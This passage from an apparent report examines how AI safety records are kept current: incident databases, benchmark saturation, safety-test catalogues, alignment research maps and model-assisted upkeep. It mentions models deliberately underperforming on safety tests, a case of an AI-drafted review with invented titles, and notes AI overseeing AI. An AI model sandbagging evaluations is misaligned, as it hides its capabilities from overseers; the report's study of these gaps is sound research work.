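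The OECD says that it does not verify the news stories and that entries may contain errors. Its methods page gives the average number of new incidents and hazards as "around 10" a day in one place and 30 in another. The monitor is good for noticing that something has happened, but a reader who needs an accurate history of an event should look for a record that a person has edited.

### Why a list of harms does not show research gaps

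A list of harms or risks can help people state safety questions and judge which are important. MIT, for example, has surveyed experts about which risks will cause the most severe harm. But a question is a research gap only if nobody has answered it. Researchers may already know how to prevent a severe risk, and a list of risks rarely records what they know.

For example, at least nine of the incidents added between May and July 2026 involve false quotations or citations in legal documents. A lawyer can prevent this harm by looking up every case before filing, so the incidents do not by themselves identify an unsolved problem. Why lawyers skip this check, or how to stop models from inventing cases, may be an open question, but someone has to state it and find out what others have tried.

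An incident database could also have no entries on a research problem that remains unsolved. Marlow's invented entry, for example, concerned models that deliberately underperform on safety tests. If a model did this successfully, there might be no victim and no news story, and so nothing for the database to record.

Comparing databases helps only a little in finding research gaps. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026), in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, suggest that researchers look for risks with extensive academic coverage but few recorded incidents, or the reverse. A mismatch is a good reason to read further, but a risk may have few recorded incidents because it is rare, because existing precautions work, or because nobody reports them. Only some of these explanations point to a research gap.

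Someone has to add information to a record of harm before it describes a research gap. In Incident 1482 of the AI Incident Database, scammers reportedly imitated the voice of a Washington man's daughter to extort $13,000. The details below are invented to show what an editor would need to add.

| Information to add | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Existing remedies | Families agree on a code word; some phone companies use software to flag cloned voices |
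| Evidence that they work | The software caught 95% of cloned voices in clear recordings, but nobody has tested it on phone calls |
| Unanswered question | Can software catch 90% of cloned voices on ordinary calls and wrongly flag no more than one genuine call in 1,000? |
| Search record | An editor searched two research databases on 1 December 2026 and found no such test |
| Condition for closing | Two independent teams reach those rates against current voice-cloning tools |

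MIT has begun to collect some of this information. It has a separate database of mitigations (ways to reduce risks), and Michaels and colleagues are exploring how to link it to the risks, which would fill in the first row. In its guidance for AI assistants, MIT tells them to keep mitigations separate from evidence that the mitigations work. That evidence belongs in the second row.

Filling in the rest would take much longer. At two hours per entry, one person would need 3,450 hours, or about two years of full-time work, for a first pass through MIT's 1,725 entries, and the earliest searches would be out of date by the end. Working through the 24 subject areas instead would be quicker, but an area like "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" is too broad to ever have a condition for closing it.

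One of the frameworks that MIT added in December 2025, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, was already a list of research gaps, with 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. MIT's researchers used it as a source of risks, and the details they extract describe each risk and where it came from. A reader who wants to know which questions have since been answered would have to check them one by one.

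## Catalogues of safety tests and of what remains untested

Unlike a list of harms, a catalogue of safety tests helps show which risks can be tested for, because a risk with no entry may be an evaluation gap. A gap can also appear when an existing test stops distinguishing safer models from more dangerous ones, so a catalogue has to record when each test stopped working as well as when it was introduced.

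### How a test wears out

Most of these tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. A benchmark can become less useful over time because authors usually publish their questions online and developers train models on text from the web, so a model may score well from memory. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) advises authors to encrypt the questions or mark them with a unique code so that developers can filter them out of the training data, but authors cannot make developers do so. OpenAI dropped a popular test of programming skill because of leaked answers and flawed marking, as it explained in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

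A benchmark also wears out when the leading models all score about the same, which researchers call saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure it from the gap between the best score and the fifth-best. They divide that gap by its standard error, roughly the amount by which it would vary by chance with a different set of questions. If the result is R, then:

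saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap could easily be due to chance and close to 0 when it is clearly real. Akhtar and colleagues treat 0.7 or more as high saturation. They use the square root of the number of questions to keep a few huge benchmarks from distorting the results. A 400-question test therefore counts as if it had 20.

The table follows an invented safety test, which consists of 400 harmful requests. A model's score is the share it refuses.

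| Date | Best score | Fifth-best score | Saturation index | Status in a catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 62% | 35% | 0.04 | Covered |
| January 2025 | 85% | 66% | 0.13 | Covered |
| January 2026 | 97% | 94% | 0.81 | Covered |

As of January 2026, the test hardly distinguishes between the leading models. They may all have learned to refuse harmful requests in general, or their developers may have trained them on these particular requests or very similar ones. Someone would have to write new requests to find out. If the models refused only 70% of those, there would again be a gap in safety testing, but the catalogue would still list it as "Covered". In a test of dangerous knowledge, high scores are bad news, and once every leading model passes, the test cannot show how much more the next one knows.

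Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. The share was 43% for benchmarks less than two years old and 55% for those over five, a difference that could be due to chance. The total of 29 depends heavily on the formula. If the invented test counted all 400 questions, its index for January 2026 would fall from 0.81 to about 0.01. When the researchers made the same change to the real benchmarks, the benchmarks' ranking stayed much the same, but only 18% remained in the same saturation band out of five. The sample leaves out benchmarks without reasonably up-to-date scores. It also consists largely of tests of general abilities such as reasoning and coding, so the share for safety tests could be quite different.

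Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, too few to be conclusive. Benchmarks assembled by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues advise authors to decide, while designing a benchmark, what will prompt them to revise or retire it.

### Three catalogues and their last updates

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, came with a repository of tests for social and ethical harms. In *SafetyPrompts* (2024), Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed open data sets for testing and improving the safety of language models. Reuel and colleagues scored the quality of existing benchmarks.

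| | Weidinger repository | SafetyPrompts | BetterBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A test for a harm | A data set | A benchmark, with quality scores |
| Promise | None; a "snapshot" that could later become a living resource | Continuous updates | Continuous updates |
| Latest known position | October 2023 paper | 149 data sets on 4 April 2025, unchanged that November | 24 benchmarks, according to its home page in September 2026 |

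Weidinger and colleagues sorted tests by area of harm, by type of output, and by whether they examined a model's abilities, its interactions with people or its effects on society. Three quarters of the tests concerned text, four concerned audio and none concerned video. Of 83 tests of how AI systems represent groups of people, 60 covered text alone. The researchers point out that a risk with no tests is clearly a gap, but that even many tests do not show that a risk is covered. Their counts are now three years old, and SafetyPrompts cannot show whether anyone has since filled the audio and video gaps, because it covers only text.

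Röttger and colleagues put 44 data sets online in January 2024 and asked for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit, which brought in 51 more. They found another 49 by following references, for a total of 144. Of these, 113 were in English only, and very few contained realistic conversations between people and models. Fifty-nine of the data sets came out in 2024, up from 43 in 2023, and Röttger's team expected 2025 to set another record.

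The website fell behind just as more data sets were expected. Röttger's *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety* listed 149 data sets on 4 April 2025, a week before the conference version of *SafetyPrompts* came out. A copy of the site from November had the same date and total. Even at 2024's pace, researchers would have published more than 30 more data sets by then. The site named one maintainer, Röttger, then a postdoctoral researcher like Marlow in the invented entry. Its entries give each data set's size, purpose, language and licence, and the date Röttger added it, but no model scores, so readers cannot tell which tests are no longer useful.

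Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks from 0 to 15 on 46 criteria. The average scores were 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.6 for maintenance and 6.2 for implementation. Seventeen of the benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their original results. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, had the lowest overall score.

The maintenance criteria cover working code, a way to send feedback and a named contact. Reuel and colleagues set no criteria for retirement, because they could not judge it for benchmarks still in use. A saturated benchmark could therefore get full marks for maintenance.

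BetterBench offers its assessments as a "living database", but in September 2026 its home page still had an invitation to meet the team at a 2024 conference. The team may have added assessments without updating the home page. Reuel had moved on to help lead the saturation study. Academics advance their careers more by publishing a new paper than by adding to an existing database, as biologists found with theirs.

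### Working code and informative scores

Many benchmarks are published without a clear maintenance plan. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) examined 56 medical benchmarks and found no such plan for 45 of them and no public feedback channel for 35. Authors without a plan may still look after their work. According to *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), 87% of papers that introduced safety benchmarks had accessible code, compared with 44% of other papers on the same topics. The benchmark authors also replied to users faster and changed their code more often. Even with working code, though, a benchmark can't distinguish between models once they all get full marks.

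To notice when a benchmark is saturated, a steward needs scores from many models over time. Epoch AI publishes benchmark results with software that lets users follow the best score on each benchmark. A newer project, EveryEvalEver, collects other people's results in a single format. Contributors can leave fields blank, and software converts results from three common testing programs and several leaderboards into that format, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. Stewards could use such collections to calculate a saturation index without running tests themselves, though blank fields would make some scores hard to compare.

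### The end of Papers with Code

Researchers used to look up benchmark results on Papers with Code, which Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched in 2018. It linked machine-learning papers to their code and ranked methods by their scores on each benchmark. Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) records that the site joined Facebook AI, part of what is now Meta, in December 2019. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) quotes a commitment from that time to keep the site "a neutral, open and free resource".

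Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025. The site had 9,327 leaderboards, and its address now leads to a list of popular papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Codesota says Meta gave no notice, but Codesota is building a replacement, so it has an interest in stressing what users lost.

*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) describes the closure as a case where maintaining the site no longer matched the host's priorities. An anonymous commenter who claimed to have managed the site at Meta wrote that the company had let it "rot". If that is true, the site lapsed before it closed. Like CVE, it depended on a single funder. Thousands of researchers relied on the site, but none had a say in whether it continued.

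People saved copies of the data on GitHub and Hugging Face. Codesota considers the data safe but notes that nobody updates the GitHub copy. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* reports that some historical tables and links to independent code were lost and can't be fully recovered. Even a complete copy of the old results could not show that a benchmark has since become saturated.

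Hugging Face said it would continue the work, but it accepts results only for models that are publicly available on its own site, whereas Papers with Code took results from anywhere. Hugging Face's rule excludes the closed models that many leading developers sell, and a safety test may look far from saturated if the strongest models' results are missing.

In May 2026 Niels, a Hugging Face engineer, relaunched PapersWithCode at a new address (Niels, 2026, *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*). He told an online forum that AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and that he was checking the results himself for now. He had started with prominent papers only.

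Checking matters because software can put scores from different test procedures in the same ranking. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), which covers methods for analysing networks, warns of this problem and notes that even people find it hard to judge whether two results are comparable. It also shows why a current record is useful. In 57% of the papers that reported results on one benchmark, every more elaborate method scored below the best known result for a simple type of neural network. Some of the results for the simple network may be newer than the papers they beat, but anyone choosing a method today needs to know about them.

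### A leaderboard that closed on purpose

Hugging Face, by contrast, replaced the tests in its Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available language models, with harder ones when models approached human performance, as *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports. The company kept the first version's results public in the *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*.

In February 2025 the company found that its software had been marking some correct mathematics answers wrong because of their formatting. After it rescored 3,751 submissions, the average score on the mathematics test rose by 4.66 percentage points and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking, according to tairc in *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. A leaderboard therefore needs considerable upkeep even when the models and questions stay the same.

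A month later burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead", and listed alternatives. Its users therefore knew that it had ended and where to go next, while Papers with Code users found error messages. Writing a retirement notice takes very little work, but someone has to be following the leaderboard closely enough to do it.

### Who lists the missing tests

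The UK government publishes Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models. Epoch AI uses it with Inspect Evals, a shared repository of ready-made tests. Both make existing tests easier to run, but a risk that nobody can test for has no entry in such a repository, so readers have to notice its absence themselves.

Research papers describe the missing tests more directly, but their commitments to publish updates vary. Weidinger and colleagues made none. Röttger and colleagues promised to keep adding data sets, but not to recheck the gaps they had found in the coverage of languages and realistic conversations. Ziosi and colleagues promised a living repository for their open problems in risk management, which is a broader subject than missing tests.

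The maintainers of a repository like Inspect Evals are also well placed to list gaps, because they see new tests as they arrive. They could add an entry for each important risk that has no adequate test, record when someone last looked for one, and reopen the entry if a later test becomes saturated.

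## Maps of unsolved alignment problems: which were kept up

Since at least 2017, several groups have tried to map the wider set of unsolved safety problems, of which missing tests are only one kind. Their maps usually put alignment at the centre. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, drew an early one, and the Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS) planned to replace it. AISafety.com, a website for people who work in the field or want to, maps organisations instead of problems. The Shallow Review summarises current technical research, and the Singapore Consensus, which followed an international conference, sets out research priorities.

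| Attempt | Start | Maintainer | Funding | Latest known update | Why it stopped or continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute map | By January 2017 | Richard Mallah wrote most of it | Not stated | January 2017 | The planned successor never appeared |
| CLAIS | By 2020 | A consortium with volunteer help | Not stated | No new map published | The volunteer stopped in April 2021, and the consortium wound down |
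| AISafety.com map | 2023 | Small non-profit | About $100,000 a year for the whole site | March 2026 | Paid staff follow a schedule of checks |
| Shallow Review | 2023 | Arb Research and collaborators | None at first, then donations and grants | December 2025 | Donors pay for one edition at a time |
| Singapore Consensus | 2025 | A Singapore government agency with two partner organisations | Not stated | July 2026 | A second conference produced a second edition |

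The table includes only maps that left public traces. An abandoned private spreadsheet would not appear in it, so the table offers some evidence of why maps lapse but not of how often they do.

### A map that stopped in January 2017

The Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment Research Landscape* is an interactive diagram of research topics, from machine learning to ethics and governance. Clicking on a topic opens a discussion of it, and the lines between topics have notes on how they are related. The accompanying document lists its last edit as January 2017, five months before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The map therefore cannot cover research on how those models fail.

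The value alignment map was still online in September 2026. Its opening page had no date but warned of problems in Internet Explorer, which Microsoft retired in 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Research Landscape*, a companion map of technical work, was also undated and had the same warning. One reader who found the value alignment map useful in 2021 later spent about half an hour looking for a newer version, then asked publicly whether one existed.

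A volunteer on the planned successor replied that Mallah had wanted to turn the map into a "Body of Knowledge" covering current machine learning and more general future systems, with contributions from universities and companies. A consortium, CLAIS, would oversee the work. *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021), its entry in an online directory, lists research gaps among the subjects the group meant to document.

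The volunteer had offered to help with the interactive version. By their own account, in 2020 they badly overestimated both their web development skills and their ability to work during a lockdown. They never published a prototype, and stopped work in April 2021. The volunteer said the consortium wound down for unrelated reasons, but did not explain them. This is one participant's recollection, so it is better evidence about why no prototype was published than about why CLAIS ended.

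The plan to replace the old map may have made the lapse more likely. Mallah could have added new papers to the map without a consortium or a new interface, but once a replacement was on the way, nobody had much reason to do so. When the replacement project failed, there was still no one assigned to update the old map. The directory entry is also out of date. It still lists the consortium as "Active" and has not changed since October 2021.

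### A map of organisations with a schedule

AISafety.com's map faced a similar risk at first. A charity called Nonlinear paid a bounty for the 2023 version, and its creator knew of no plans to fund further work. The map survived because AISafety.com now maintains it as one of several lists. *Map of AI Safety v2* (Robertson, 2025) announced a rebuilt version with 16 categories, including governance, funding and conceptual research. The new version lists discontinued projects in a "graveyard", so readers can see which projects have ended.

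The site's maintainers used to update it as they heard of changes. They have since published a schedule that calls for testing the map's links at least every month and reviewing all its listings at least every three months. Staff check faster-changing lists more often, looking for new events twice a week and checking every two weeks whether funders are accepting applications. Scheduled checks cover entries that nobody has written in about, which a list that relies on tips can leave untouched for years.

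A preview version of the site's *About us* page lists 1.25 salaried employees and more than 30 volunteers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund provides about $100,000 a year for salaries and costs such as hosting. These may be draft figures, because one founder's biography on the page was still placeholder text. The figures cover the whole site, so the map alone costs less.

Readers catch some of what the staff miss. Four days after Robertson announced the new map, a reader asked whether the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, was missing on purpose. It wasn't, and Robertson added it the same day. Another reader was about to suggest adding a "last updated" date when they noticed by accident that there already was one. Robertson then moved the date to just below each page's title.

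Regular checks do not catch everything. In late March 2026 the map still gave an outdated total for MIT's risk repository, as did some of MIT's own pages. A checker can confirm that a project still exists without noticing that its description is out of date.

Organisations are also much easier to check than research problems. Most have a website and staff who answer emails, so a volunteer can find out in a few minutes whether a laboratory is still operating. AISafety.com's schedule includes asking the owners of active volunteer projects for an update every six months. A research problem, such as detecting deception in language models, has no owner to ask, and a volunteer would need specialist knowledge to judge whether a laboratory's latest paper answers an open question.

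Before adding some lists of suggested projects to AISafety.com, Robertson asked their authors what they would change, since the posts were about two years old. This check takes little effort and could also work for a list of research problems, provided its author has followed the subject since and is willing to reply.

Automatically updated collections still need a maintainer. In March 2026, the site's *Volunteer projects* page listed the Alignment Research Dataset, which regularly gathers alignment research from the main sources and is used by AISafety.com's chatbot. The page gave the project's status as "Active" but also said that it "needs someone to maintain it".

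### Three editions of the Shallow Review

In 2023, Gavin Leech, founder of the research company Arb, wrote in the first edition of *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* that "existing maps of alignment research are mostly too old to guide you." Each entry in the review is a research agenda, a line of work that may involve several teams and many papers. The 2023 edition included any agenda that Leech had heard of and that at least one person had recently worked on. He expected the post to contain more than ten mistakes. He signed off "See you in 5 years," but he and his collaborators published another edition the next year.

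| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | About 200 | About 300 | About 800 |
| Time per entry | Not stated | About one hour | About two hours |
| Outside checks | Conversations with about two dozen researchers | Comments from invited reviewers | Ten friends reviewed a draft of about 80 pages; the team then asked 50 researchers for a quick review |
| Funding | None | About $10,000 from donors, $5,000 from Open Philanthropy and a private top-up | Coefficient Giving, plus $10,000 from a donor |

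McAleese and eight co-authors posted the third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, on 17 December 2025. According to the review's *Methodology* page, they collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, along with all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They added posts from two online forums and links from newsletters, conferences and social media, for a total of about 3,300 candidate links.

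Language models then extracted details from the links, filtered out irrelevant ones and suggested an agenda for each of the rest. The team gave the models one simple task at a time and watched the results. The models still missed relevant work in systematic ways, so people reclassified every link that had passed a deliberately loose filter. The team also had a model reorganise the categories to fit the new papers, but was unhappy with the results.

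The reviewers did not catch every error. After publication, someone from AE Studio, a company the review covers, reported that all three of the company's listed outputs had the right links but invented titles. The entry also cited a critique that did not exist, with an obvious placeholder as its web address. The commenter concluded that text from a language model had been left in by mistake. The authors said they had written the whole review themselves, except for the language model use they had disclosed. People whose work an entry describes can find such errors more easily than a general reviewer, because they recognize an invented title without having to click every link.

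An agenda can also be hard to retire. The team moves agendas without public output that year to a separate list, and those known to be inactive to a graveyard, usually after asking the people involved. One reader of the 2024 edition thought the listing for OpenAI's Superalignment team was out of date because the company had dissolved the team. An author replied that the agenda was continuing elsewhere, and the reader accepted this. Other readers found that the spreadsheet listed one organisation twice, and that a critic had apparently deleted a critique the review linked to.

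The team estimates that the field is growing by about 20% a year, and expects that at some point it will no longer make sense to produce such a detailed list by hand, even with language models. The 2025 edition of the review covered about 70 agendas at two hours each, or 140 hours. If the number of agendas grew by 20% a year, the same work would take about 290 hours in 2029. Collecting papers, redesigning the categories and handling reviewers' comments would take extra time.

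The sums sought and given for updates have so far been small. In *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, Leech (2024) asked for $8,000 for an 80-hour update that would reuse the old categories and rely on readers to correct it. A more careful edition would cost $13,000, and $17,000 would also cover more academic work and a polished report for policymakers. Open Philanthropy contributed $5,000, as recorded in its *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research*. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda paid towards the cheapest version because he doubted that much had changed since 2023. He expected it to have more errors than a costlier edition, but thought commenters would find most of them.

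A person who ran earlier editions has funded the next one in full, apparently for 2026, through Manifund, a website where donors back projects in public. The donor disclosed the connection and said that neither they nor Arb would take any of the money. They thought the categories would probably need rebuilding by hand again, because earlier experiments with an AI-made version had been "extremely lacklustre". The review has continued beyond its founder's unpaid first attempt, but each edition still needs a new funding decision.

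### A yearly edition or continuous editing

The 2025 team has considered making the review "real-time rather than annual", and said they would discuss it "once we've recovered". An annual schedule gives them time to recover and fits the way donors pay, because each edition is a project with a budget and an end. The year in the title shows readers how old the information is, and the team has to reconsider every agenda for each edition, including those nobody has written in about.

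Publishing in editions causes delay. The 2025 edition covers work up to 30 November 2025, so a student who opened it a year later would have to find the intervening work elsewhere. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Leech that posts like this should come out every few months. A new edition can also make an agenda harder to follow over time. In 2025 the team replaced the main division, between "understanding" and "control", with one between methods that look inside a model and methods that study its behaviour. It also split and merged many agendas. Without stable identifiers, a reader cannot always tell whether an agenda has ended or moved.

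Continuous editing reduces the delay only for entries that somebody edits. One reader suggested keeping the 2024 review in a public repository where researchers could correct their own entries or add missing ones. Researchers know their own work best, but they also have an incentive to make it look important. A commenter on the first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, predicted that it might be "a rare moment of clarity". The commenter pointed out that updates take a lot of effort and that people start trying to influence a list once they care about it.

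A complete check every year, with dated corrections in between, would keep most of the benefits of both. The Shallow Review already invites corrections after publication. It would need to add a permanent code for each agenda and a visible date for each change. Yearly checks would be too infrequent for a security registry, but many research questions stay open for more than a year.

### Lists of open problems

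The Shallow Review starts from what researchers are doing, while papers on open problems start from what nobody has done yet. The 2024 survey on language models by Anwar and colleagues is one of the largest of these papers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) covers tools for governing AI. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) covers interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

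Each of these papers gives a researcher a good place to start, but it will still list answered questions as open unless its authors revise it. Ziosi and colleagues would help anyone who later maintains their list, because they identify who is best placed to address each problem and separate problems that lack scientific agreement from those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management. A maintainer would look for new experiments on the first kind of problem, and for changes to standards or company practice on the second.

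Matching titles would not be enough to link these lists to the Shallow Review, because one line of work may bear on several problems and some problems may have nobody working on them. In its section on interpretability, the Shallow Review recommends "the Open Problems paper", probably the one by Sharkey and colleagues, as a strong way to frame the field, but calls such frames "not useful for descriptive purposes".

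The Singapore Consensus is unusual among these lists because it has a second edition. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) reported the priorities from a conference in April 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) updated them in July 2026 after a second conference, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The Future of Life Institute, whose own map had lapsed, supplied part of the secretariat.

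The table traces five research areas from the first edition (2025) to the summary of the second (2026), where progress on them might be reported.

| Research area in 2025 | Section in 2025 | Section in 2026 | What the 2026 summary adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining a system's purpose | 2.1 | 2.1 | Researchers should find ways to measure and prevent models' reinforcement of users' harmful beliefs |
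| Building the system | 2.2 | 2.2 | Filtering training data is the safeguard that is hardest to remove from openly released models |
| Checking that it works as specified | 2.3 | 2.3 | Testers should attack groups of AI agents working together |
| Monitoring AI systems | 3.1 | 3.1, under a broader title | Companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to check the overseer |
| Monitoring the wider AI ecosystem | 3.2 | 4.1 | For tools that detect abusive images, the main barrier is now standards and adoption |

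Only the second and fifth rows include how well any solution works or how close it is to use. The fourth describes a problem that has become harder, and the other two list work still to do. These areas are far broader than the questions in the other papers, so none could ever be marked "solved". Casper and Mindermann wrote the summary to guide funding, standards and international cooperation, so it makes sense to concentrate on what is urgent. A doctoral student choosing a topic would also want to know which questions others had answered since 2025.

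The section numbers don't always refer to the same topic from year to year. Section 3.2 covered monitoring the AI ecosystem in 2025, but covers controlling and evaluating highly capable systems in 2026. Casper and Mindermann moved ecosystem monitoring into a new fourth part on societal resilience to failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The change was sensible, but a funder's document that cites "section 3.2" now needs to give the year, as do citations of OWASP's risk codes.

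Casper and Mindermann also observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. An up-to-date list of research problems would therefore need to record separately whether researchers have found a solution and whether companies use it. Otherwise a steward might keep a solved problem listed as open because the harm continues, and researchers might spend time inventing a second solution when the first is not being used.

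### Calls for a live database

People in the field have asked for something more complete. One online post calls for a "live, regularly-updated and highly visual database" of safety questions and the progress on each, and suggests that software could do most of the updating. Another, *Mapping AI safety orgs to threat models*, asks whether anyone has matched organisations to the dangers they address, so that funders can see the gaps. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* presents a new map because its author knew of no single overview. Copies of the first two posts show no comments, so nobody offered there to do the work. This is weak evidence about demand, since few people may have seen the posts.

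The Shallow Review's website comes closest to grouping current work by problem. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) counts the agendas that might help with each problem on a list from 2023. It gives 24 agendas for "Value is fragile and hard to specify" and six for "Corrigibility is anti-natural", the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. These counts measure attention. They don't show how close a problem is to being solved, or whether it needs more researchers or only a better idea. The authors describe the matches as their best guesses about what each agenda would help with if it succeeded.

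A first attempt at the missing database need not be expensive. Checking Anwar and colleagues' 200-odd questions once a year, at the Shallow Review's two hours per entry, would take a little over 400 hours. At the $100 an hour implied by Leech's 2024 budget, that would cost about $40,000, less than half what AISafety.com spends in a year. However, the Shallow Review describes itself as shallow because its authors are not specialists in most of what they cover. They can list an agenda's new papers in two hours, but an expert may need much longer to decide whether one of those papers answers a question, as the mathematicians who checked AI answers to Erdős's problems found.

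A steward would also get less help from outsiders than AISafety.com does. Organisations have a reason to correct their own listings, because they want visitors to find them. The people most eager to report that a research problem is solved will often be those who believe they solved it, so the steward will need someone else to check.

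## Trials of automated upkeep

Rechecking a few hundred research questions by hand would cost tens of thousands of dollars a year, so stewards have good reason to try using language models for some of the work. Researchers have measured most carefully how well models find relevant studies and copy facts from them. There is less evidence on how well models sort entries or keep summaries current. The largest public test of whether models can tell which problems are solved has taken place on the Erdős problems website, where people still confirm each change.

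### Finding studies and extracting their data

otto-SR is an experimental system in which language models do most of a systematic review, from the first search to the analysis. Cao (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, compared it with graduate-level researchers who followed the usual practice of working in pairs. In the first test, each side had to decide which of 32,357 records belonged in five reviews. The second test involved copying 4,495 pieces of data from the studies in seven reviews.

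| Measure | otto-SR | Human pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant records rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data copied correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

At these rates, if a search returned 10,000 records, of which 100 were relevant, otto-SR would keep 97 of the relevant studies and the human pairs would keep 82. But otto-SR would also keep 208 irrelevant records, about two thirds of everything it passed on, so someone would still have to read 305 papers to find the 97. If copying errors are independent, an entry with ten details would be entirely correct about 49% of the time with otto-SR and about 10% of the time with human pairs.

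Cao's team then had otto-SR redo and update a whole issue of 12 Cochrane reviews. It screened 146,276 records and finished in two days, compared with an estimated 12 years of work for one person. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, and wrongly excluded no studies in about three quarters of the reviews. Two people then reviewed every discrepancy, and the two days may not include their time. With the corrected data, an effect became statistically significant in two reviews and lost its significance in a third.

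With a system like otto-SR, it could take little work to learn whether a review needs updating, and people would have to check only the reviews where the system finds something.

Otto-SR was less consistent at assessing studies than at finding them. A later version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* adds a test of how well otto-SR rates the risk that a study's design has biased its results. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference ratings, it scored 0.98 for randomised trials and 0.95 for observational studies, but 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests. AI safety papers follow fewer shared conventions than any of these, so a steward could not assume that otto-SR would reach the higher scores on them.

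In 2026 otto-SR was still unreleased, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, so other teams could not try it on their own topics. It used models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Companies have since released much stronger models, so a current system would probably make fewer mistakes.

### Sorting and summarising

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026) describes a pipeline that has sorted more than 1,000 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and other governance documents. Researchers at MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built the pipeline. It labels each document by its legal status, the kinds of AI system it applies to, and the risks, organisations, industries and stages of AI development it covers. CSET's notice of the work gives the number of documents but no error rate.

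Even a low error rate can hide a gap in coverage. Suppose 20 of 1,000 documents address a particular risk, and the software misclassifies 5% of the documents that address it and 5% of those that don't. It will find 19 of the 20 and wrongly add 49 of the other 980. The total of 68 is more than three times the true number, and a funder may conclude that lawmakers are already addressing the risk. Reading the 68 documents would expose the mistake in a few days, so checks by hand are most useful in the smallest categories.

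AI incidents are harder to sort because some of the labels require judgement. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents by details such as the alleged developer, the cause and the severity of the harm. When a delivery robot crashes into a bus shelter, the news story will usually name the company, but people may disagree about how severe the harm was. The specialists who scored software flaws for the NVD's inspectors agreed exactly on only eight of 69. If people agree that seldom on incidents too, a classifier that matches one person's labels has mostly learned that person's habits. A steward therefore needs to know how often two people agree before judging the software. It also helps if the software can leave a record unlabelled when it has too little detail, as OWASP's classifiers did for 14% of records.

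Models can write summaries quickly, but someone still has to notice when a summary has become wrong. The OECD's software writes its summary of an event once and doesn't update it. Longterm Wiki's makers used language models to build the whole site, a large reference on AI risk. Its pages displayed update schedules, but the site later carried a warning that readers should not rely on it being current. The schedules were no better evidence of upkeep than the automatic "2026" at the foot of Marlow's page. This single case doesn't show whether models could have kept the pages current if someone had run and checked the updates.

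### Tracking which Erdős problems are solved

AI first helped the Erdős website as a search tool. Scientific American reported in February 2026 that Sawhney had found a forgotten solution by asking ChatGPT, and that he and Sellke then found solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. From October to February, AI tools helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, mostly by finding work that mathematicians had already published.

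Volunteers began to update the list much faster. Quanta Magazine counts 111 changes from open to solved in the 20 months to August 2025, fewer than six a month. *Erdős problems in the AI era* reports 177 between September 2025 and September 2026, or about 14 a month. AI explains only part of the increase, because Bloom also let visitors comment on problems from August 2025, and a community formed around the site. Volunteers reversed six "resolved" labels in late 2025 and none in the first nine months of 2026.

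Yet the list of unresolved problems grew from 640 to 645, because Bloom and his contributors added new problems slightly faster than others came off.

Volunteers confirm each change of status on a wiki that the mathematician Terence Tao created, and Bloom confirms each change on the website. The two usually agree, but not always. In *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, a discussion that Huschenbeth (2026) began, Bloom called the choice of status for many problems "somewhat of a matter of taste". For example, a proof may cover all large numbers and leave a finite calculation for the small ones. Problem 580 is "decidable" on the wiki but still open on the website, perhaps because the remaining calculation is far too long for any computer.

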